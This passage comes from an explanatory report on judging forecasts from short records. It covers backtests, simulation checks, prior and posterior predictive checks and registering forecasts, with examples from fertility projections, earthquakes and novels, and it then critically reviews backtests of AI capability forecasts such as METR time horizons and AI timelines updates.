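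In their backtest, this raised the coverage of the 80 per cent regional intervals from 68 to 75 per cent. The backtest may slightly overstate the improvement, because they estimated the correlations from data up to 2010, which included the test period. They had too little data to estimate the correlations from the earlier years alone.

Shared shocks also make a large backtest less informative than it looks. In the test from 1995 by Alkema and colleagues, 19 per cent of outcomes for 1995–2000 fell below the 80 per cent intervals and 4 per cent fell above, when 10 per cent should fall on each side. If the errors for the 196 countries were independent, 19 per cent would be about four standard errors too high, strong evidence of a fault in the model. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.11 and the errors followed a bell curve, 19 per cent would be 1.4 standard errors too high, and one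 unusual period could explain it. For this purpose, the 196 countries would provide about as much information as 22 independent ones.

Successive forecast errors for the same country are related too. *Flexible Modeling of Demographic Transition Processes with a Bayesian Hierarchical B-splines Model* (2023) therefore scores only the latest held-out observation from each country. Bürkner and colleagues advise forecasters to add up the log scores of separate series only if the series are independent, and otherwise to score the model's joint prediction for all the series at each step.

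Someone forecasting Martin's sixth novel could pool his series with other long fantasy series. That would give a much better estimate of how long a typical character lasts, which Vale had to infer from 24 characters. It would help much less in estimating the chance that an author divides a book by character, unless several other authors had done the same.

### Simulating data with known answers

A forecaster can use a computer to generate any number of artificial instalments. Vale fitted the model to 100 artificial tables with known parameters. This check tested the program and the fitting method, but not whether the model is true.

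Liu and Raftery ran such a check on their method for estimating past fertility, using 1,000 artificial sets of surveys and censuses that resembled Nigeria's. On average, the 80 per cent intervals contained the true values 85.9 per cent of the time and the 95 per cent intervals 95.1 per cent. Coverage of the 80 per cent intervals ranged from 72 per cent for the late 1970s to 95 per cent for the late 1990s, whereas chance alone would produce differences of only two or three points with 1,000 repetitions. The artificial surveys had the biases that Liu and Raftery had already estimated for the real ones, so the check could not test whether those estimates were right.

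A stricter version draws new parameters from the prior for every artificial dataset. If the program is correct, the 80 per cent intervals must contain the true parameters 80 per cent of the time on average, however short the sequence. The forecaster can therefore attribute any clear departure from 80 per cent to a mistake in the program or the fitting.

Simulation can also show whether a backtest could reveal a faulty model, before anyone runs it on the real instalments. The forecaster generates many short sequences from a process that differs from the model in some specific way, runs the whole backtest on each, and counts how often the result would lead them to reject the model.

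A backtest with only a few rounds can fail to detect a large fault. Suppose a model's intervals are half the proper width, so its 80 per cent intervals contain only 48 per cent of outcomes. The backtest has three independent rounds, and the forecaster wants at most a 5 per cent chance of rejecting a calibrated model. At least two of the three outcomes will fall outside a calibrated model's intervals about 10 per cent of the time, so the forecaster can reject a model only if all three do. This happens with the faulty model 14 per cent of the time, so the test would fail to detect the fault in six cases out of seven. The forecaster would need 14 rounds to have at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The forecaster can calculate these probabilities directly in this simple case, but simulation also works when the model is refitted at each origin or the outcomes are correlated.

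### Checking what the model implies

A prior predictive check can reveal problems in a model without a backtest. It generates data from the model before fitting, to see whether the prior allows sensible outcomes and rules out absurd ones. Vale's prior for the average of log λ, where λ is a character's average number of chapters per book, had a standard deviation of 1,000. If its centre was near zero, the prior gave a 49 per cent chance that a typical character would average more than a million chapters per book, and only about a 1 in 570 chance that the average would be between 1 and 80. These probabilities are plainly implausible, and simulating a few books would have made the problem obvious.

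Ruling out absurd values can require little expertise. Alkema and colleagues limited the fastest possible fall in a country's fertility to between 0.25 and 2.5 children per five years. They based the upper limit on China's fall of about 2 children, the fastest on record.

A posterior predictive check simulates data from the fitted model and compares some feature of the simulated data with the same feature of the real data. For example, only about 1 per cent of sets of chapter counts simulated from a Poisson distribution with Arya's average would vary as much as her real counts. But among 24 characters, there is about a one in five chance that at least one simulated set would vary that much, so this is weak evidence against the model.

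The gap in book 4 is much stronger evidence. If Jon Snow, Daenerys and Tyrion were all on stage throughout, with independent Poisson counts at their average rates, all three would be absent from the same book less than once in a billion books. A forecaster who knew nothing about the division of the novel could see from this check that the gap needed explaining, but would have to find the explanation elsewhere.

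Passing such a check is weaker evidence than a good forecast, as is any match with the past. The forecaster also has to choose a feature that the fit doesn't automatically reproduce. An average is usually a poor choice, and the longest gap or the largest change between consecutive instalments is often better.

It also helps to know how far the forecast moves under other reasonable priors. Alkema and colleagues assumed that fertility eventually returns to 2.1 children, roughly the level that keeps a population stable, and estimated that 90.6 per cent of the gap to that level remains after each five-year period. The table shows Italy's central forecast, starting from 1.38 in 2005–2010, under their assumption and two others, with the speed of return unchanged. The UN's older projections stopped at the 1.85 level shown in the table. Ciganda and colleagues found that fertility tended to rise over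 15 years from levels below about 1.5 and to fall from levels above it.

| Assumed long-run level | 2020–2025 | 2045–2050 | 2095–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.56 | 1.77 | 1.98 |
| 1.85 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.77 |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 1.45 | 1.48 |

The published 80 per cent intervals for Italy were 1.52 to 2.02 in 2045–2050 and 1.68 to 2.26 in 2095–2100. If the long-run level is assumed to be 1.5, the central forecast falls below both intervals. The intervals therefore depend heavily on the assumed long-run level but leave out the uncertainty about it. A backtest on Italy alone could hardly have shown which level to assume, because after 15 years the highest and lowest forecasts differ by only about one standard deviation of the forecast error. When reasonable assumptions give such different results, the forecaster should publish the range of results or include the uncertainty about the assumption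 in the prior.

### Registering the forecast

Forecasters can rule out hindsight by registering a forecast, which means putting it in a dated public record before the outcome, together with the scoring method, the baseline and the rule for deciding what counts as the outcome. This prevents them from changing the model, switching to a more favourable scoring method or dropping an inconvenient instalment after seeing the result. The rule about outcomes is important because an outcome can be ambiguous. For example, forecasters of Martin's sixth novel should say in advance how they would score their forecasts if he published the book in two volumes.

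Ciganda and colleagues have published forecasts for 2038 that provide a useful test because they differ from two established forecasts. The table shows how many of 130 countries and territories have fertility below each of two thresholds. The Global Burden of Disease study is an international research project that also forecasts fertility.

| | Below 1.5 children | Below 1.3 children |
|---|---|---|
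| Reported in 2023 | 44 | 19 |
| Ciganda and colleagues, 2038 | 58 | 12 |
| United Nations, 2038 | 42 | 11 |
| Global Burden of Disease, 2038 | 57 | 24 |

The first count separates the UN from the other two, and the second separates the Global Burden of Disease study from the others. But small errors could change the counts considerably. A simpler model in the same paper puts only 50 populations below 1.5. The two models classify only ten populations differently, and both place all ten between 1.43 and 1.53. Scoring the predicted rates themselves would be better. The forecasters would also need to agree on whose estimates to use as the outcome, since the three sources already give different figures for average fertility in 2024.

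Registering forecasts doesn't provide more outcomes to test them against. The test above takes until 2038 and covers only one period of world history, whose shocks will affect many of the 130 populations at once. If many forecasters register predictions, some will still succeed by luck, but readers can at least count the failures.

Common targets make that count easier. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (Lauer, Brown and Reich, 2020) describes a 2015 contest in which two US agencies invited forecasts of dengue in San Juan, Puerto Rico, and Iquitos, Peru. The targets included the number of cases in a year and the height of the epidemic's peak. Lauer and colleagues also point out that if a forecast of an epidemic leads a government to prevent it, the forecast will look wrong, a difficulty that sunspot forecasters never face. They suggest making separate forecasts for different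 interventions, and a forecaster can register all of them in advance.

### What to report

Readers can't judge a small backtest unless they know what information went into it. *Empirical evaluation of prediction intervals for cancer incidence* tests predictions for 1993–1997 in five Nordic countries. The predictions used trends up to 1987 but the later population figures. The paper discloses this and adds that coverage would probably have been even lower with population forecasts from 1987.

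The Parkfield backtest that included every earthquake can serve as an example of what to state. It still needs a baseline, and a simple one assumes that earthquakes strike at random times, with the average interval seen so far. If that average is *m* years, the 80 per cent window runs from 0.105*m* to 2.30*m* years after the last earthquake. A full report would give:

1. The instalments, and any left out. There are seven earthquakes of about magnitude 6, from 1857 to 2004, and the test omits none.
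2. The forecast origins. The test makes three predictions, each one earthquake ahead, and the first uses three intervals.
3. What the forecaster knew. Each fit uses only earlier dates, but anyone who chooses the model today knows all seven.
4. Every model tried. There are two besides the baseline: the interval method and a straight line through the dates.
5. The score for each round. With 80 per cent windows, the interval method scores 58, 53 and 67 years and the baseline scores 48, 43 and 48. Lower is better, so the baseline wins every round.
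6. Whether other reasonable choices change the result. With 95 per cent windows the ranking reverses, and the interval method averages 33 years against the baseline's 77. Nobody fixed the level in advance, so neither method can claim a win.
7. The number of independent outcomes, which is three at most.
8. The forecast for the next instalment, and how to score it. The interval method's 80 per cent window for the eighth earthquake runs from 2014 to 2044. The forecaster should register it with the baseline's window and score both at the 80 per cent level.

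## What have backtests of AI progress forecasts shown?

Forecasters of AI progress also work with short records. Most forecasts concern frontier systems, those better than everything before them, and companies release only a few of these each year. Researchers usually track progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. These have short records too, because most become too easy to be informative within years or even months.

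The available records of computing power and capability often cover different systems. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, collected public data on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Only seven had both an estimate of the computing power used in training and a time horizon, a widely used measure of the length of task a system can complete. A test of whether computing power predicts time horizons would therefore have only seven data points. These seven are not a random sample, because none of the 35 systems with downloadable weights had a time horizon, and 19 of the other 27 had no estimate of computing power.

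### Three rounds on six benchmarks

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran an expanding-window backtest on 38 AI systems and six benchmarks. They sorted the systems by release date into four groups of about equal size and predicted each group after the first from the earlier ones, which gave three rounds of testing.

They first compared four predictors of a system's benchmark score. The errors below are root-mean-square errors on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.068 is 6.8 percentage points.

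| Predictor | Error on later systems |
|---|---|
| Combined score on the other benchmarks | 0.068 |
| Rating from users who compare pairs of answers | 0.080 |
| Computing power used in training | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

Someone forecasting next year's systems can't use the two most accurate predictors, because nobody can rate a system or test it on other benchmarks until it exists. They can assume a release date, but forecasts based on release date had the largest error. Pimpale and colleagues therefore also tested two-step forecasts, which first predict the rating or combined score and then use it to predict the benchmark score. They scored these forecasts only on frontier systems.

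| Starting point | Direct forecast | Through the user rating | Through the combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.082 |
| Training computing power | 0.119 | 0.197 | 0.105 |

The differences between the best methods are too small to mean much, since each round contained few frontier systems. Pimpale and colleagues chose the second-best method, which goes from release date through the user rating, because ratings were available for almost all frontier systems. This was a fair way to choose because it didn't depend on the scores. But they did not compare any of the six methods with a no-change baseline. Some of their test periods also lasted only two months, although they went on to forecast almost a year ahead.

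Their main forecasts were for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, they predicted a success rate of 54 per cent for systems with a simple set of tools and 87 per cent for systems with the best publicly known tools. The corresponding figures for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, were 55 and 66 per cent. On RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks on which human experts score 1, they predicted a score of 0.73.

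The best public score on SWE-bench Verified is the easiest to check. According to *The November Revolution* (2026), part of an online history of AI releases, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 79.2 per cent in late November 2025. If nothing beat that by January, the forecast of 87 per cent was about 8 points too high, close to the backtest's typical error of 9.5 points. The paper cites a public score of 62.2 per cent for a system with elaborate tools, so a no-change forecast would have missed by 17 points.

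This is one outcome, so it is weak evidence for the method. It also went against the paper's warning that the forecast might be too conservative because it ignored recent gains from letting systems reason for longer. The 54 per cent forecast is harder to score because someone would have to run the same simple tools on systems from January 2026.

The 54 and 87 per cent figures are forecasts for two different setups, so they are not the ends of a prediction interval. Pimpale and colleagues did give intervals for dates. They expected the best systems to reach 90 per cent on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For expert level on RE-Bench, the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

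### A backtest at a turning point

A forecaster can get a longer record by joining benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 1,324 scores from 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks. They gave each system *m* an ability $C_m$ and each benchmark *b* a difficulty $D_b$, and assumed that

$$\text{score}=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

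where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A system whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Systems that took both an easy and a hard benchmark link the two, which puts old and new systems on one scale. On this scale, frontier ability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

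Ho and colleagues then found that a straight line fitted to data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They attribute the underestimate to reasoning models, AI systems trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Every system that advanced the frontier after the cutoff was a reasoning model.

They deliberately chose the most pessimistic cutoff date for their method. This is more honest than choosing a flattering one, but a single cutoff chosen with the outcome already known can't show how large the error usually is. A strict backtest would use several cutoffs. It would also re-estimate all the abilities at each one, because later benchmark results change the estimates for earlier systems.

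A break in the trend is hard to establish, even when it looks clear in hindsight. Ho and colleagues fitted two joined lines to the frontier and found that the best join was in April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. They then tested the method on artificial data in which they knew whether the pace had changed. It usually detected a real doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also found an acceleration in 38 per cent of the artificial records that had none. A forecaster who switched to the steeper line whenever the method detected a break would often be reacting to noise.

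The pace seems to have increased again since then. Epoch AI, a research group that employs several of the paper's authors, now publishes a regularly updated index based on the same approach. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, used this index to assess progress at the AI company Anthropic, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If that is right, extending the 0.55 trend from late 2025 would have underestimated Anthropic's progress, just as the line from September 2024 underestimated progress at the frontier.

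### Intervals that contained every past value

Some governments regulate AI systems whose training computation exceeds a threshold, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many systems will exceed these thresholds. For the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, its 90 per cent interval for the end of 2028 is 103 to 306 systems.

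As a check, they ran their model for the years 2020 to 2023. Its 90 per cent intervals contained all 24 past counts, which they call "considerable evidence" that the intervals for future years will also contain the outcomes. Half of the counts were of systems above fixed thresholds:

| Threshold | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 2 (0–4) | 9 (8–27) | 29 (19–60) | 54 (36–128) |
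| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 3 (0–3) | 8 (3–10) | 19 (13–44) |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 4 (0–5) |

The numbers in brackets are the 90 per cent intervals. Four of the 12 cells are 0, with an interval of 0 to 0. Almost any sensible model would have got these right, because nobody had yet trained a system that large.

The more serious problem is that Kumar and Manning fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes every year they checked. One input, for example, is the share of a year's training compute that goes to the largest system. They drew this share at random from between 5 and 50 per cent, because past shares had mostly fallen between 10 and 50. They set aside 2018, when one system took about 78 per cent, as an outlier. Because they chose the range to cover past shares, they could expect the resulting intervals to cover the past years too.

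The intervals are also wide. For the other 12 counts, which were of systems within a certain distance of the year's largest, the upper end is typically about seven times the lower end. In 2021, the interval for the closest group ran from 1 to 19, and the actual number was 4.

The 24 counts are not independent tests, because any system above 10²⁵ FLOP is also above 10²⁴ and 10²³, and all the counts come from the same four years. If each year counts as one independent outcome, calibrated 90 per cent intervals would contain all four outcomes 66 per cent of the time. Intervals that were much too narrow, with a true coverage of 70 per cent, would still do so 24 per cent of the time.

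Finally, Kumar and Manning checked a different version of the model from the one they used for the forecast. Training compute grew by a factor of 6.3 a year in their historical data, but the forecast assumes that total AI computing power will grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year, a weighted average of the historical rate and another group's projection. They also changed how the model draws the largest system's share. Both changes may be improvements, but it is impossible to tell from the years 2020 to 2023.

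The claim of considerable evidence is therefore too strong. The check shows that the model can reproduce the history it was built from, which is useful but much weaker evidence than a successful forecast. The count for 2024 comes closer to a real test, because Kumar and Manning left that year out of the fit. The model gave 23 systems above 10²⁵ FLOP, with an interval of 18 to 27, and Epoch AI counted 24. But they had set the size of the year's largest system to its known value. They acknowledge that they often had only six data points to set a parameter's range. An expanding window starting with 2017 to 2019 would have given them four proper rounds of testing.

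### METR's time horizons

The best-known trend in AI forecasting comes from METR, which measures the length of a software task by the time a skilled person needs to finish it. An AI system's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR (2026) describes the curve behind the estimate, which is equivalent to

$$P(\text{success on a task of length } t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

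where *h* is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits both numbers to each system's results, then plots the horizons against release dates. GPT-4, released in 2023, has a horizon of about four minutes.

METR originally found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, but 185 in 2024 and 135 in the first part of 2025. A forecaster in August 2025 therefore had to choose between the long-run rate and the faster recent one.

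Two later systems allow a test of both rates. METR put the horizon of GPT-5, released that month, at 2 hours 17 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. The table uses each system's horizon to predict that of a later one.

| System predicted | Starting horizon | At 210 days per doubling | At 135 days per doubling | METR's estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3.3 hours | 4.0 hours | 4 h 49 min (1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min) |
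| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 h 49 min | 6.2 hours | 7.1 hours | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66 hours) |

The faster rate is closer both times, but all four predictions fall inside METR's intervals. A forecast of no progress, which repeats GPT-5's horizon, would also have fallen inside the interval for Opus 4.5. In the earlier cases, such as earthquakes and chapter counts, the outcome was known almost exactly. Here the upper end of the interval for the outcome is about 11 times the lower end, so we could not detect even a good forecasting method's advantage in a few rounds.

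The intervals are wide partly because METR had few very long tasks. METR calculates them by repeatedly resampling groups of related tasks, then single tasks, then attempts. When a system solves nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate its limit. The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that allowing for this uncertainty widened the intervals by 14 per cent. A systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount does not change the trend's slope.

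### Four curves that fit equally well

Even a reliable estimate of the doubling time isn't enough to forecast progress, because the doubling time may be changing. A Bayesian reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to AI systems' ability over time. A straight line corresponds to a constant doubling time, estimated at 4.3 months (95 per cent interval 3.7 to 5.1). A quadratic curve speeds up, a power law can speed up or slow down, and a saturating curve levels off.

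All four fitted about equally well. The table shows when each one reaches two horizons, measured in human working time, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Curve | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
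| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

Each interval assumes that its curve is correct, so none includes the uncertainty about which curve to use. A forecaster who publishes only the straight line's interval for the 125-year horizon leaves out most of the quadratic's interval. The choice of curve depends on the forecaster's prior beliefs about AI progress, such as whether AI systems will speed up the research that produces their successors. The reanalysis also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and the data barely changed the prior for that date.

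The comparison of fits used leave-one-out cross-validation, which mostly tests how well a curve fills gaps in the record. An expanding window would be closer to real forecasting, but it could hardly distinguish between the curves either, because they nearly agree over the next few months and each new horizon is so uncertain. Even the dates for a one-month horizon overlap, and any date from March to October 2028 would be consistent with the straight line, the power law and the quadratic.

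In the comments, a reader with access to METR's methods pointed out that METR has data back to GPT-2 in 2019. The reader expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole period best. When the reanalysis was extended to the older systems, the curves still fit about equally well, but the longer record has a visible bend that a single smooth curve does not fit well. Adding old data gives the forecaster more points, but they may come from a period when progress worked differently.

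### When the measuring instrument changes

A time horizon depends on the tasks as well as the AI system. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1, which uses a new set of tasks and new testing software. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 systems it had measured before, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available. Most of the new estimates fell within the intervals around the old ones.

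However, the intervals are so wide that a change in the trend could go undetected. Costa compared seven systems that had horizons on both versions and found that one doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95 per cent interval 1.02 to 1.39). A doubling time of 5.5 months on the old scale would therefore become about 4.6 months on the new one, without any change in the AI systems.

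The difference affected at least one published forecast. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AI will automate AI research, used time horizons to set the dates in its model. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group shortened its assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 because of the new version and newly released systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median date for an AI that can replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Costa's estimate suggests that much of the shorter doubling time could have come from the new tasks, though seven systems are too few to say how much.

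The scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some changes in the trend's slope may reflect this unevenness rather than changes in the pace of AI progress.

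Nguyen and Fithian's version predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's, according to several proper scoring rules. This supports their horizon estimates but does not test any forecast, because they held out tasks and never used the release dates in fitting. They also note that 29 per cent of the human times are expert estimates, because either too few people finished the task or METR could not use their times.

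Forecasters also can't easily check the trend against independent measurements, because 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit came from METR's time-horizon programme. These results share tasks and methods, so one flaw could affect all of them. Costa recommends that forecasters fix the rules of the backtest in advance, state which version of a benchmark they are predicting, and explain how they will link it to any replacement.

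### Forecasts that met the future

Several forecasters have published predictions and then compared them with what happened. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, contained many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress during 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress, such as an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's time horizon was less than a third of that.

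The next forecasts soon looked too low. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach a median of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Cotra had already raised the median above the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours. A few weeks later, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. From there, the time horizon would reach about 36 hours by the end of the year even at the slow historical rate of one doubling every 210 days, and about 65 hours at the 135-day rate.

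In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the January forecasts were much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. The estimate of 12 hours was very uncertain, so Cotra also looked at the individual tasks. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours at least some of the time. This is good evidence that the system was near the limit of what METR could measure, but it doesn't show how far beyond that limit the system could go.

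Cotra's forecasts may never get a clean score, because METR stopped updating the original chart after Claude Mythos in May 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published its replacement on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new collection includes far longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but AI systems do worse on work that needs judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. A 100-hour horizon on the new tasks would not mean quite the same as one on the tasks Cotra had in mind.

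The AI Futures Project had meanwhile begun to rely less on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that nobody knew how long a time horizon AI would need to replace human programmers, or whether any horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagreed strongly about how far the trend would accelerate, which is the same problem as with the four curves. The group added two measures, the speed-up that AI gives programmers at leading companies and those companies' revenue.

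Less than three months later, new evidence contradicted the revised model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, and METR guessed that AI had caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

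If the figure of 1.7 is right, the model's forecast was badly wrong, but the figure is uncertain. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total acceleration implies a range of roughly 1.2 to 2.4 for the part due to AI, and the model gave values near the lower end a much higher probability than 1.7. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

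Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping the model and discarding the simulated futures that did not match METR's November estimate. The filtered model gives a median of February 2027 for an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, while their simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028. All of the forecasters now think such an AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Because Lifland and colleagues filtered the model to match the November estimate, its agreement with that estimate is not evidence that its dates are right. They considered several explanations for the original miss, including wrong parameter values and faults in the model's structure, but reached no firm conclusion.
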